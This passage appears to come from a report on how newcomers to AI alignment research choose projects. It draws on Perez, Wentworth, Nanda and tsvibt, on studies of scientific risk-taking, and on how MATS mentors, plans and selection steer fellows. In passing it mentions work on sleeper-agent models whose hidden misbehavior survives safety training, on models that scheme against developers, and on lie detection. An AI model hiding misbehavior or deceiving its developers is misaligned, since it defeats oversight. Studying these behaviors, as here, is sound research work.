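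Perez calls a project choice top-down when the researcher starts from an important problem and looks for an approach, and bottom-up when the researcher starts from a technique or result that seems promising and then looks for a problem it helps with. Most of his projects mix the two. For example, his team chose to work on making models resist deliberate attacks because it expected jailbreaks to do serious harm soon. It then relied largely on experiments to choose between retraining the model, monitoring it and using its internals.

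### The exchange between Perez and Wentworth

Perez defends bottom-up choice mainly because trying an idea now takes so little time. To start work on whether models know they are being tested, he just asked a model a question to see if the answer was interesting. If the direction turns out not to matter, he has lost a few hours, and if it looks promising, he can show colleagues a concrete result, which is easier to judge than an abstract proposal.

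Perez thinks starting from a quick experiment works best just after a new kind of model appears, when nobody has yet tried the obvious ideas. In the early days of GPT-3, a day or two of trials was enough to start a project on teaching models through written feedback. Quick experiments help less when researchers are unsure what would be worth demonstrating. Perez worked on a study of "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behavior that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove. The idea came partly from a week that his colleague Evan Hubinger spent thinking about which kinds of misbehaving model they should build.

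He also says that a purely bottom-up approach will probably work less well for junior researchers, unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks the one they have. He finds working at Anthropic draws him toward the more interesting problems, so even his quick experiments start from other people's judgment of what matters. A newcomer working alone doesn't have that help. *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* likewise says that an experienced researcher's willingness to supervise a project is a very strong reason to do it.

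Perez still thinks many newcomers make the opposite mistake. They spend a month or more reading criticisms of every direction until nothing seems worth trying, when they could do a training run in an hour.

John Wentworth, who compiled the list of common bad first ideas, was the commenter who doubted that quick projects on popular subjects make much difference. He expects Perez's method to produce publications reliably, but thinks someone else would have done most of that work anyway. In the example above, anyone who tried the new model that week might have noticed the same lies.

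In his reply, Perez conceded that working forward is controversial among researchers on the Alignment Forum, and said that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He also does top-down work, including the sleeper agents study. But he thinks some promising agendas have too few people, and that someone who works quickly and well might double the amount of good work on them. He agreed that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor or already get more work than they deserve.

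### Ideas or execution

Perez suspected that the disagreement was partly factual, about whether alignment has a greater shortage of good ideas or of people to carry them out. He says researchers have long discussed many areas without turning the discussion into experiments. Wentworth thinks most newcomers arrive with the same few bad ideas. If so, more people working on those ideas would add little.

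Neither of them gave figures, and the answer probably differs between agendas. A newcomer can ask the people behind an agenda which questions they want answered and whether anyone is working on them. If two people are working on the agenda, a third could make a real difference, but if fifty are, someone else will probably run the obvious experiment. Luikham's study had no comparison with a monitor that reads the text, which suggests that at least this part of lie detection still needed people to run experiments.

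AI agents have probably strengthened Wentworth's objection since then, at least for projects with a ready-made score, because a newcomer's quick attempt is now more likely to duplicate existing work. They have helped less with the execution that Perez thought was missing, which is turning a vague worry into a good test.

### Borrowing a question

Neel Nanda advises beginners to borrow a question and leave research taste for later, because he thinks people should start with the skills that give the quickest feedback. A beginner finds out within minutes whether their code runs, but may wait months to learn whether a question was worth asking. He expects the skills learned first to make taste easier to learn.

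Nanda expects early ideas to be poor. Novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones. He thinks it can be useful to pursue an idea that seems certain to be great and discover that it isn't, especially in a project of only a few days. When a reader asked how a beginner could tell beforehand whether a question was new or its answer already obvious, he replied that this was a matter of taste and recommended not caring about it when starting out.

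Newcomers who start from a promising experiment without caring whether it matters to safety may keep that habit. Someone who extends a paper on probes, presents the result at a workshop and extends it again may have collaborators and a reputation in probing before they ever ask whether probes matter. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a 2025 LessWrong post, tsvibt warns that people often go for years without questioning their assumptions, even when doing so would change what they work on, and by then they are stuck in a research career built on them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.) Another LessWrong commenter suspects that the field also selects for strong engineers who make immediate progress on ready-made problems without thinking about which directions matter.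 These are impressions, and neither writer has data on how long such habits last.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team often recommends that early-stage researchers compromise by starting in a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, choosing a tentative proxy task, exploring for a few days, and then deciding whether to change the task. In its own exploratory work, the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. A researcher who wants more time should set a new limit and extend only once. A beginner who follows this advice can still borrow the question but has to reconsider it every few days.

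### The case for core problems

tsvibt thinks most work called alignment research avoids the hard part, which is to understand minds well enough to design one that does what people want. The most important problems are hard to state clearly, so they attract less funding and mentorship than problems with a score. In a comment, he compares the task to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. Most current alignment research, in this comparison, amounts to making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. He doesn't consider it useless, because it can help other people see the risks and so slow the development of dangerous AI.

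He advises beginners to play the builder and breaker game perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and to play it on complete proposals for safe AI. Someone who examines only one component may not notice that the proposal has just moved the hard part somewhere else. When a proposal fails, he wants them to guess at a much wider class of proposals that would fail for the same reason, then argue against their own guess. He suggests not reading much beyond a few of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings, because nobody has yet written down the right questions.

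Looking for flaws in alignment proposals gives a newcomer something to do on the first day, unlike a goal such as "solve deceptive AI". But this work may take years to produce a result that anyone else can act on.

tsvibt attaches several warnings to this advice. He wrote the post quickly, says it does not represent a consensus, and offers no evidence for it. He worked on the problem for about a decade and doesn't know whether his mentoring succeeded. He doesn't particularly recommend that anyone try, since he thinks it's more important to stop research that makes AI more capable. He expects people who do try to make sacrifices, and tells them that they may not be cut out for it and that this is fine. He would rather they decided the price was too high than took a loosely related job and persuaded themselves that it addressed the hard part. One commenter added that the ability to do this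 work is itself hard to recognize, perhaps even for the person who has it, and that many people overrate their own big ideas.

He has suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week investigating alignment from scratch. He thinks this may have worked for a few, but guesses that most adopt the opinions of the place they work. Five hours sounds like far too little by Perez's estimate of a project's fixed overhead, though someone thinking alone would have fewer meetings and papers to keep up with.

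### Breakthroughs that nobody could have justified

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, raised a more general objection to starting from a theory of impact in a comment on the December 2025 post in which DeepMind's team explained its change of course. He argued that for the most important breakthroughs, it is nearly impossible to give a theory of impact in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, while considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. He thinks such reasoning steers people away from important science, which is often driven by curiosity. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly complains that when researchers pursue both understanding and a measured score, they end up favoring the score. The work that survives is then whatever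 beat a simple baseline, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model better.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental approaches. He argued that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Ngo answered that such work may reduce risk, but only with luck, and that it can also do harm. He wants more research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a solution works. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the research that made AI dangerous, and hesitated to encourage more people to follow their curiosity.

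DeepMind's team had partly anticipated the objection in the post. The team accepts that undirected science may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to pursue it. But they expect that too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it, and they say the hard part is knowing which ideas to persist with.

To choose between curiosity and planning, a newcomer would need to know how often each fails. Newton and Darwin can't show that, because they are examples of success, like the fields on Potts's list. Newton's curiosity also led him to spend years on alchemy, with nothing comparable to show for it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 projects have no theory of impact, and that one of those 500 produces the only breakthrough. Nobody could have justified that breakthrough in advance, but a project without a theory of impact would still have only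 a 1 in 500 chance of producing one.

### Novel and conventional research in biomedicine

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans compared the rewards of conventional and novel research across a whole field in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015). They built a network from about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts that linked two chemicals whenever an article covered both. A study could repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical.

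From 1983 to 2008, 85.8 percent of the links in published work repeated known ones, 12.4 percent were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. The rarer strategies earned more citations on average, but the number varied more from paper to paper. To compare the strategies, Foster and colleagues calculated

expected citations = P(publication) × average citations once published

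| Type of project | Average citations in three years | Chance of publication needed to match a conventional project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links | 8.38 | The same |
| Adds a new link | 11.00 | 0.76 times as high |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 0.65 times as high |

If 80 percent of conventional projects led to a publication, projects that added a new link would need a 61 percent publication rate to match them in expected citations, and those that introduced a new chemical would need 52 percent. Foster and colleagues think the real rates for these projects are lower, which would make conventional research the better bet for someone who only wants citations. They couldn't check this because their data don't include projects that never led to a publication. The list of famous breakthroughs also leaves out failures.

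They also found that winners of 137 scientific prizes had published somewhat more of the rare kinds of work than other scientists. They suggest that the hope of such recognition explains why scientists take as many risks as they do. But prize committees reward risky work that succeeded, and the study doesn't establish whether the winners took more risks, had better foresight or were luckier.

These results fit Wentworth's suspicion that easy projects lead reliably to publications, but they don't show that top-down choice is better, because a researcher can start from a serious threat and run a conventional test, or find something new while playing with a model. Citations also don't measure whether anyone became safer. Commenting on another study of biomedical research, a scientist told Inside Science that stepwise progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation.

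The age of a field may matter too. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a companion study, which found that research in a field grows more conservative over time, although growing riskier would be more efficient. According to Rzhetsky, concentrating on a small area works in new fields, where many experiments have a good chance of finding something. This supports Perez's advice when the project studies a new kind of model, and Wentworth's criticism when many people have already worked on the subject.

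### Grants that tolerate early failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the methods that grew out of it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells this story but warns that it may not be typical. The story also doesn't fit Ngo's argument very well, because the reviewers objected that the project was unlikely to work, not that it had no use.

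The study, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011, compares two ways of funding biologists. NIH grants typically last three to five years, pay for a specified project, and are hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds the person for five years at a time, usually renews at least once, and gives detailed feedback. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment still get two years of funding while they look for other support.

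Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes who depended mainly on ordinary grants. HHMI had not chosen its scientists at random, so the researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled them in earlier publications, funding and other respects. They then compared how each group's output changed:

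effect = change for HHMI scientists − change for similar prize winners

| Papers published | Estimated effect of HHMI funding |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Among the 5 percent most cited | +55% |
| Among the 1 percent most cited | +97% |
| Cited less than anything the scientist had published before | +35% |

The last row comes from a simpler comparison of the two groups after appointment. HHMI's scientists had more great successes and more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. They also changed topics more. But the difference in output appeared only after four or five years.

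The study can't fully separate the effect of tolerance for failure from that of HHMI's other advantages. HHMI scientists had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The selection panels may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do original work anyway. Selection is a less likely explanation for the increase in flops, though Azoulay and colleagues don't rule it out.

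### Why beginners may be different

HHMI looked for scientists who had already published an important paper without their former supervisor. Those it appointed typically ran laboratories of 10 to 25 people and published an average of 29 articles in the five years after their appointment. More freedom lets these scientists use judgment they have already shown. A beginner with the same freedom might take as many risks but choose them much less well, which is why Perez wants juniors to have a mentor and Nanda wants them to use someone else's question.

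A twelve-week fellowship would also end long before a benefit that takes four or five years to appear. HHMI can accept extra flops because it funds many scientists and needs only some of them to succeed. A newcomer has one project and may need results to show when applying for the next position. Foster and colleagues recommend separating job security from productivity early in a career, but most newcomers to alignment have no such security.

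Foster and colleagues' results are hard to apply to beginners because the study pooled papers from scientists at every career stage and left open how their strategies change over time. A newcomer can't tell from the averages whether it is better to take a risk in a first project or a later one.

For beginners in alignment, the closest thing to HHMI's terms is an idea tsvibt mentions, which is to pay newcomers to investigate the problem from scratch for one to four years. He calls it the obvious way to test whether someone can contribute, but admits it would be expensive for everyone involved and might waste most people's hopes. He guesses that most people who can't contribute notice fairly quickly that they aren't making progress.

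## How do mentors and programs steer the choice?

A program of ten or twelve weeks is too short for newcomers to investigate alignment from scratch, so mentors narrow their choice of project. Neel Nanda thinks this takes little of a mentor's time, because research taste is quick to use once acquired, though acquiring it is slow. He meets each pair of his MATS fellows for an hour and a half a week, mostly to help them choose a problem, design an experiment that could settle it, and recognize a dead end.

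Fellows make much of the choice when they choose a stream, before they arrive. For the program that starts in January 2027, MATS has applicants rank streams while mentors rank applicants, and some streams also require a research proposal. How much choice fellows have after that depends on the mentor. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows said they had total control over their research direction. Another quarter picked from a list or were given a project, and the rest were in between. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that mentors most often "shaped" a fellow's project, though some assigned topics or offered a list.

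### How much freedom mentors leave

Some mentors assign the project. In the autumn 2026 program, according to MATS, the mentors of a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". Assigning the project mainly guards against work that is irrelevant to safety, since the mentor presumably has a reason to want the result. It guards against an overly grand project only if the mentor has already narrowed the direction. The mentors of another stream, on models that scheme against their developers, also set the direction, but they warned applicants that they didn't yet know exactly what the project would look like, so a fellow there still has to find a first experiment. Fellows with assigned projects also get the least practice at choosing, and may finish a project without being able to explain why anyone wanted it.

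Mentors who offer a list of projects leave more of the choice to the fellow. On MATS's *Megan Kinniment* page, Kinniment, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, lists several projects that have interested her and promises to talk through the options. One is a benchmark in which models judge what score an AI agent's attempt at a task would have received. A newcomer could start on it within days by collecting attempts that already have scores. Another is to find out what fundamental weaknesses keep models from being dangerous, which could occupy a research group for years. Every project is likely to matter because an experienced mentor picked it, but the fellow needs the conversation to find out which ones fit into twelve weeks.

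Anthropic's stream adds a trial period. Researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows can pitch their own, and fellows then have about a week to try projects before submitting preferences. Assignments follow in the second week, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. In the summer 2026 version, which MATS also describes, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations made pitches. A fellow drawn to lie detection could use the week to check whether a model tells enough spontaneous lies to study, and choose a different project if it doesn't. Of these streams, this one protects best against projects without a workable first step, although a fellow who tries four pitches has only a day or so for each.

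Other mentors choose the project through discussion with fellows. Stephen Casper, whose stream covers technical questions in AI governance, refines ideas with fellows where their interests and skills overlap. On MATS's *Stephen Casper* page he writes that "almost all AI research has little to no practical value", and that the choice will depend above all on a clear and good theory of impact. He usually ends a project by putting a lot of effort into getting the paper to the people who need it. Threat-model projects in the stream on MATS's *Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe* page are also meant for a particular audience, and may end in briefings for decision-makers instead of academic papers. These mentors guard mainly against irrelevance. The mentor of a stream on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical theory of goal-directed systems, discusses topics freely but aims to settle on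 one by the second week, which limits how long a fellow can spend on a huge question.

Fellows have the most freedom when they propose the project themselves. One biosecurity mentor in the autumn 2026 program gives them "wide latitude", including for ideas he hasn't considered, but keeps a veto to ensure the choice is "both useful and viable". These conditions resemble the decision test and the first-step test. Fellows can also try several projects in the first week. According to MATS, another mentor, in the policy and governance track, asks for a proposal or two right away, then spends a week or two revising them with the fellow and perhaps trying small experiments. Letting fellows choose freely doesn't guard against either mistake without a veto or a trial of this kind.

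Even a flexible mentor has a reason to steer fellows toward topics the mentor knows. Jacob Merizian of the UK AI Security Institute offers to suggest projects, help brainstorm, or guide one that the fellow already has. On MATS's *Jacob Merizian* page, he says he would prefer a topic that overlaps with his own work because he can then give better advice. MATS makes its most open offer in a stream for founding organizations, where it promises fellows "full freedom" to build products or organizations and asks only for rough ideas. These fellows are looking for a market more than a research question, and potential customers can tell them fairly quickly whether anyone wants what they are making.

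### The research plan

In summer 2024, MATS also asked fellows to justify their choice in a *Research Plan* of two to five pages, which it expected to take five to eight hours. Fellows had to describe a plausible threat model, a theory of impact with its main failure modes, their reason for choosing the project over others, and the work they would do during and after the program. MATS published the criteria for marking the plans out of 100. The last column below shows how a fellow might apply them to the lie-detection project.

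| Part of the plan | Points | For the lie-detection project |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: how important, tractable and neglected the work is | 20 | A model deceives its developer during training. Small models can already be tested, and few studies compare probes with reading the text. |
| Theory of impact: how the work would reduce the risk, what it assumes, and what could go wrong | 40 | If probes trained on instructed lies miss spontaneous ones, teams will retrain or replace them. This assumes that larger models lie in similar ways. |
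| Activities and outputs: specific, measurable, achievable and dated | 40 | 100 labelled lies by the end of week 1, results on a second model by week 6, a paper by week 12. If the probe flags fewer than one in five missed lies, study omissions instead. |

"Solve deceptive AI" would earn some points for the importance of its threat model but almost none for its activities. The project to raise a truthfulness score by half a point could have a perfect schedule, but its author would struggle to explain how the result reduces any risk. Under strict grading, neither could score much above half marks. But plans also earn points for being clear about their assumptions and uncertainties, so a candid, well-written plan for an irrelevant project might score higher than it should.

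Rocket and colleagues confirm the same three parts for the winter before. Ten former fellows graded those plans to give feedback and, occasionally, to inform decisions about who could stay for an extension. MATS wanted fellows to practise thinking about research strategy and to have something they could reuse in a grant application. It modelled the 2024 version on what it considered an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on AI risks, among other things. This is a sensible way to help fellows get funding, but it also teaches them to write what one funder finds persuasive.

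The plan comes too late to prevent a bad choice. Fellows handed it in about halfway through the research phase, so in a ten-week program they had already spent around five weeks on the project. In 2024 they could expect feedback only by the end of the summer. Most of the benefit has to come from writing the plan and showing drafts to a mentor or colleague, which fellows could do in the first week. In summer 2023, some fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't want an extension, and some mentors told their fellows to put research first.

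MATS has since changed the arrangement. In January 2026, MATS (2026) reported that the first milestone had been either a project proposal or a research plan, followed by a poster instead of the ten-minute talk that fellows gave in 2024. Review of the milestones is now double-blind, so fellows and reviewers don't know each other's identities. MATS combines the reviewers' verdict with the mentor's endorsement to decide on extensions. In 2024, it also considered whether the fellow had found outside funding, but the extension is now fully funded, so fellows no longer need the plan to win a grant for it.

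### Research managers

Between meetings with their mentors, most fellows see a research manager, a MATS staff member who follows the project without directing it. MATS previously offered optional coaching on planning and productivity, and the coaches didn't usually talk to mentors. In autumn 2023, it tried compulsory weekly check-ins with Ethan Perez's fellows. These covered how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, how much computing power the fellow needed, and any feedback for Perez. The manager sent Perez a weekly summary of the answers. He said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and MATS extended the system to most of its mentors that winter.

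Managers can hear about problems that fellows hide from their mentors. A fellow who suspects that the project won't produce results may not want to tell the mentor, who will decide whether to recommend an extension. One mentor said that the manager's meetings brought up small doubts and dissatisfactions that he would otherwise have noticed much later, if at all. The arrangement depends on fellows being willing to let managers pass those doubts on, so it is less private than the old coaching.

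The question about bottlenecks should expose an overly grand project within a few weeks, because the fellow will keep reporting that nothing has started. None of the four questions would expose an irrelevant project, because a fellow could truthfully report every Monday that the probe's accuracy had improved. Managers can ask more than the standard questions, and one fellow credited theirs with prompting them to think about the theory of impact. But 40 percent of the mentors who had a manager thought that managers could use more research experience. The managers on MATS's website include a former actuary and a physicist who worked toward fusion power. People with such backgrounds can ask who would use a result, but they may find it harder to tell whether the answer is right.

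### Nanda's staged selection

Nanda's stream selects people by having them do research projects that grow longer at each stage. For the program that began in January 2026, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem in mechanistic interpretability, then write up what they learned. He planned to invite about 32 of them to five weeks of online exploration in autumn 2025. The first three weeks were part-time and included projects lasting several days. The last two were a full-time research sprint in pairs. He would then choose about eight people for a twelve-week project in Berkeley, based largely on their work in the sprint.

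| Stage | People | Time a poor choice would cost | As a share of a twelve-week project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application task | Anyone who applies | 12 to 20 hours | 3 to 4 percent |
| Short exploratory project | About 32 | A few days | About 5 percent |
| Sprint | About 32 | Two weeks | 17 percent |
| Main project | About 8 | Twelve weeks | 100 percent |

(The shares assume a 40-hour week and, for the short project, three days of work.)

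Someone who spends 15 hours trying to "solve deceptive AI" will find after a weekend that they have little to write up, and can choose something smaller for the next stage or application. Irrelevance is harder to notice, because a project that improves a probe by half a point still produces a tidy write-up. Nanda filters for relevance through his own interests. He accepts any application that shows strong research skill, but says he will be more excited by problems close to his interests, and he publishes a long list of them. His approach to choosing problems closely resembles the North Stars and proxy tasks used by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which he runs.

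The earlier stages are also a competition, so a pair who realize on the eighth day of the sprint that their question was poor have a strong reason to present whatever they have as a success. Nanda reduces this pressure somewhat by saying that he values skepticism and wants to see the evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it. People he turns down can still benefit from a good sprint project. In one earlier program, five of them found other mentors and he helped eight to ten write papers.

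However, pairs may keep the project they choose in the sprint. When Nanda ran a similar selection in winter 2023–24, 30 people trained and 10 went on, and the successful pairs continued their sprint projects. The later schedule leaves about two months between the sprint and the main project, which gives pairs time to reconsider. MATS (2025) announced the same stages and numbers for summer 2026, so Nanda seems satisfied with the design.

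### Other programs and published problems

Another program, the MATS residency, starts with planning. It takes up to 30 people a year, with an intake in early 2027, and each new resident writes an individual onboarding plan with MATS staff. The plan covers a schedule of research blocks, the requirements of the resident's track, and how peers will hold each other to account. Residents therefore have to think about how to divide their time before they have spent much of it, whereas fellows have written their research plans midway. Because a schedule doesn't make a question worth answering, this arrangement seems better at preventing overly grand projects than irrelevant ones.

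People outside any program can still work on a problem from Nanda's list without applying to him. ARC also published known failure cases with its prizes for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge. Newcomers could check an idea against those cases before showing it to anyone, which gave them a partial substitute for a mentor's objections.

Funders also publish questions. The resources that MATS gave its fellows in 2024 included a request from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, for benchmarks that test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. The Cooperative AI Foundation offered grants for research in its own area. A call like this identifies someone who wants the answer, which is usually the hardest thing for an applicant working alone to do. It helps less with keeping the project manageable, because nobody meets the applicant every week to ask what has gone wrong.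 Applicants have to narrow the question themselves and set their own date for giving up. A funder can also be wrong about what will reduce risk, in which case everyone who answers the call makes the same mistake.

### Deference and similar projects

The main objection to this steering is that newcomers take on their mentor's opinions along with the project. Wentworth worried about this when he trained fellows in 2022, so he gave them very little direct feedback on their ideas to avoid getting them into the habit of deferring to him. For a few days he did criticize their ideas intensively, but he presented this as an exercise in learning to predict what he would say.

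The reader who complained about crude versions of Yudkowsky's concepts was worried about such exercises. Wentworth replied that he had designed his to keep his views separate from the fellows' own. As evidence, he said that when he disagreed with fellows, they sometimes answered that their mental model of him had predicted it, so they had kept their different opinion. He conceded that this wasn't quite direct evidence. It shows that the fellows could tell his view from theirs, but not that their own view used concepts he hadn't given them.

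Another reader thought a faster route into the field could make the field's errors last longer, because newcomers would hear plausible explanations for them early on. The reader accepted that this might be worth it as long as enough capable people came to the subject on their own, but expected the most talented students to compete for places on the faster route instead.

Rocket and colleagues worried that MATS might unintentionally steer the whole field, since it had about 60 fellows in winter 2023–24 and they put the field at roughly 500 technical researchers. They planned to reduce the share of interpretability work, which featured in 52 percent of the fellows' final presentations. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* asked whether training people for the companies that build the largest models was the most useful thing such a program could do.

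MATS chose its mentors for winter 2024–25 through what it calls a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. Twelve advisors gave 87 prospective mentors scores out of 10. MATS generally accepted anyone rated 7 or higher. It also accepted some people rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to counter biases among the advisors. Interpretability researchers made up 28 percent of mentor applicants but 18 percent of those accepted, while people working on oversight and control made up 21 percent of applicants and 29 percent of those accepted. Of the fellows, 23 percent had a mentor in interpretability. That figure isn't directly comparable with the share of presentations the year before, but the direction is clear.

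A reader complained that statistics about anonymous advisors gave outsiders too little to judge how mentors were chosen. MATS then named ten of the twelve advisors, including Perez and Nanda. Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any rating they gave themselves. Even so, some of the people who teach newcomers what a good project looks like also help choose the other mentors. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, acknowledged that funders' preferences also partly determined the choice of mentors. He was responding to a reader of the summer 2023 results who worried that projects with quick feedback were crowding out speculative ones. Kidd defended research that is often tested against reality, and said he was looking for money for more speculative work.

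Having 38 mentors instead of 20 makes the program's projects less alike, but fellows can still defer to the mentor in their own stream. The number of mentors can also overstate the variety of opinion. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, but many of those mentors pitched projects in the same session for the shared stream that Anthropic hosts. Fellows have a reason to agree with their mentor, because the 6-to-12-month extension depends partly on the mentor's endorsement. The double-blind review should help a fellow who disagrees, provided the reviewers don't share the mentor's view.

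Selection may add to the similarity or reduce it. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned and apparently machine-generated analysis that should be read with caution, reports that each stream reviewed its own applicants until summer 2026. That summer, a language model did the initial grading of about 2,200 applicants, using shared rubrics. Shared rubrics could favour one kind of researcher, though mentors still make the final choice. Applicants also have an incentive to stand out. One fellow accepted for autumn 2026 regretted writing an essay about a technique that everybody was discussing at the time, and advised others to pick a topic that few applicants would choose.

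Wentworth suggested counting how often newcomers change projects because they have changed their minds, as a rough measure of whether they are forming their own judgment. He warned that the measure would stop working if people started aiming for it. It also suits some streams better than others, because someone who tries three pitches in a week has several chances to switch, while someone who is assigned a project on the first day and has a paper due by the twelfth week has hardly any.

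## Does the steering work?

Most of the evidence that steering improves newcomers' choices comes from the people who gave or received it. Fellows in the winter 2023–24 MATS program rated themselves out of 10 at the start and at the end. Rocket and colleagues report that these ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points for research taste and 1.25 for constructing a theory of impact. The ratings rose more for technical skill (1.53) and knowledge of other organizations' research (1.93).

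On the taste scale, a 5 meant that a fellow could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a direction that would work, and an 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue good directions on their own. A gain of 1.35 is a little under half of that difference, which would be impressive for a ten-week program. But some fellows rated their skills or knowledge lower at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggest that these fellows used the scale inconsistently or realized how little they had known at first. Either would make the averages harder to trust. For example, someone who learns what good taste looks like may rate themselves lower even as they improve.

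Mentors rated the same qualities only once, halfway through, so their averages of 7.2 for taste and 7.0 for theory of impact can't show a change. The fellows' research plans had a median grade of 76 out of 100. Rocket and colleagues conclude that most fellows can write an effective plan. Nobody graded an earlier plan, though, so the fellows may already have been able to write one on the first day.

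John Wentworth trained about a dozen people in summer 2022. His very tentative impression was that the program saved the median participant about three of the five years he thinks newcomers usually need. Their project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. However, he was judging his own students by his own idea of a good project, after they had practised predicting his objections.

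None of these figures comes with a comparison group. The effect of a program is

effect = average gain of fellows − average gain of similar people who did not attend

and only the first of these numbers exists. If similar people would have gained 0.8 points in taste over the same winter, the program added 0.55. If they would have gained 1.35, it added nothing. Fellows would not have been idle without MATS. Asked what they would most likely have done instead, 24 percent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent said alignment research with one. Some of them would probably have learned to choose better projects anyway.

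### What alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46 percent) replied. Of those, 78 percent were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

The survey also asked alumni to guess what would have happened without the program. Seventy-eight percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed, but only 8 percent said MATS had made it much better. One respondent complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research.

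MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. When describing how the program had helped them, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. None of these answers refers specifically to choosing a problem, though research skill could include it. Alumni chose whether to reply, and those whose careers had gone well were probably more likely to do so.

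MATS also publishes the share of alumni who stay in the field. It gave a figure of about 80 percent in its call for summer 2026 applications and later gave 75 percent for everyone who attended before 2026, though the two figures may use different definitions. Neither measures whether alumni do useful research, since someone can work in AI safety for years on questions whose answers change nothing.

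### Do better plans lead to better results?

The 2025 survey results come from *MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned May 2026 analysis that also described the summer 2026 application process. It draws on five cohorts of applications, along with mentors' ratings, plan grades and publications, but it is not on MATS's website. MATS's *Summer 2026* page confirms the numbers of fellows and mentors, and its application page confirms the use of a standardized assessment of research taste. Neither page gives the correlations that follow, so they need independent confirmation.

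If writing a good plan helps people choose good projects, we might expect fellows with better plans to do better afterward. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, one part of the analysis, tests this with rank correlations, which compare the order of fellows by plan grade with their order by some other measure. SRP and FRP are MATS's names for the plan. Ren and colleagues also used rank correlations to compare benchmarks. Ranks matter here because MATS changed its grading scale, and the average grade went from about 80 in the eighth cohort to 2.8 in the ninth.

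When two orders are unrelated, chance alone still produces a correlation that is typically about

1 / √(n − 1)

away from zero, where n is the number of fellows. For groups of this size that is about 0.1, and doubling it gives a rough margin of error.

| Cohort | Fellows | Correlation between plan grade and mentor's rating | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.46 |
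| 8 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.31 |
| 9 | 86 | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 |

The analysis describes these correlations as decreasing, and suggests that the newest grading criteria may measure something mentors don't value. But the drop from 0.23 to 0.06 is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.16, so a drop that large would often appear by chance. The average correlation across the three cohorts, weighted by cohort size, is about 0.13, which hints at a weak link between good plans and good ratings.

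Plan grades had correlations closer to zero with publication. The correlations were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04 with whether a fellow later published, and 0.03, −0.04 and 0.04 with the number of publications. The analysis calls these "generally positive", but all six are within one standard error of zero. They don't rule out a modest link, especially in the ninth cohort, where only 14 percent of fellows had published by then. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, another part of the analysis, attributes that low rate mainly to how recently the fellows had finished. With so few fellows published, even a grade that perfectly separated them from the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with publication.

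Even a strong correlation between grades and outcomes wouldn't show that the plan helped, because able fellows might both write good plans and do good research. The analysis recommends keeping the plan because it makes fellows think. That may be right, but such a correlation can't test it.

### Tests of taste and of agreement about risk

In summer 2026, some MATS streams also asked applicants to take a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with whether at least one stream put them on its ranked list.

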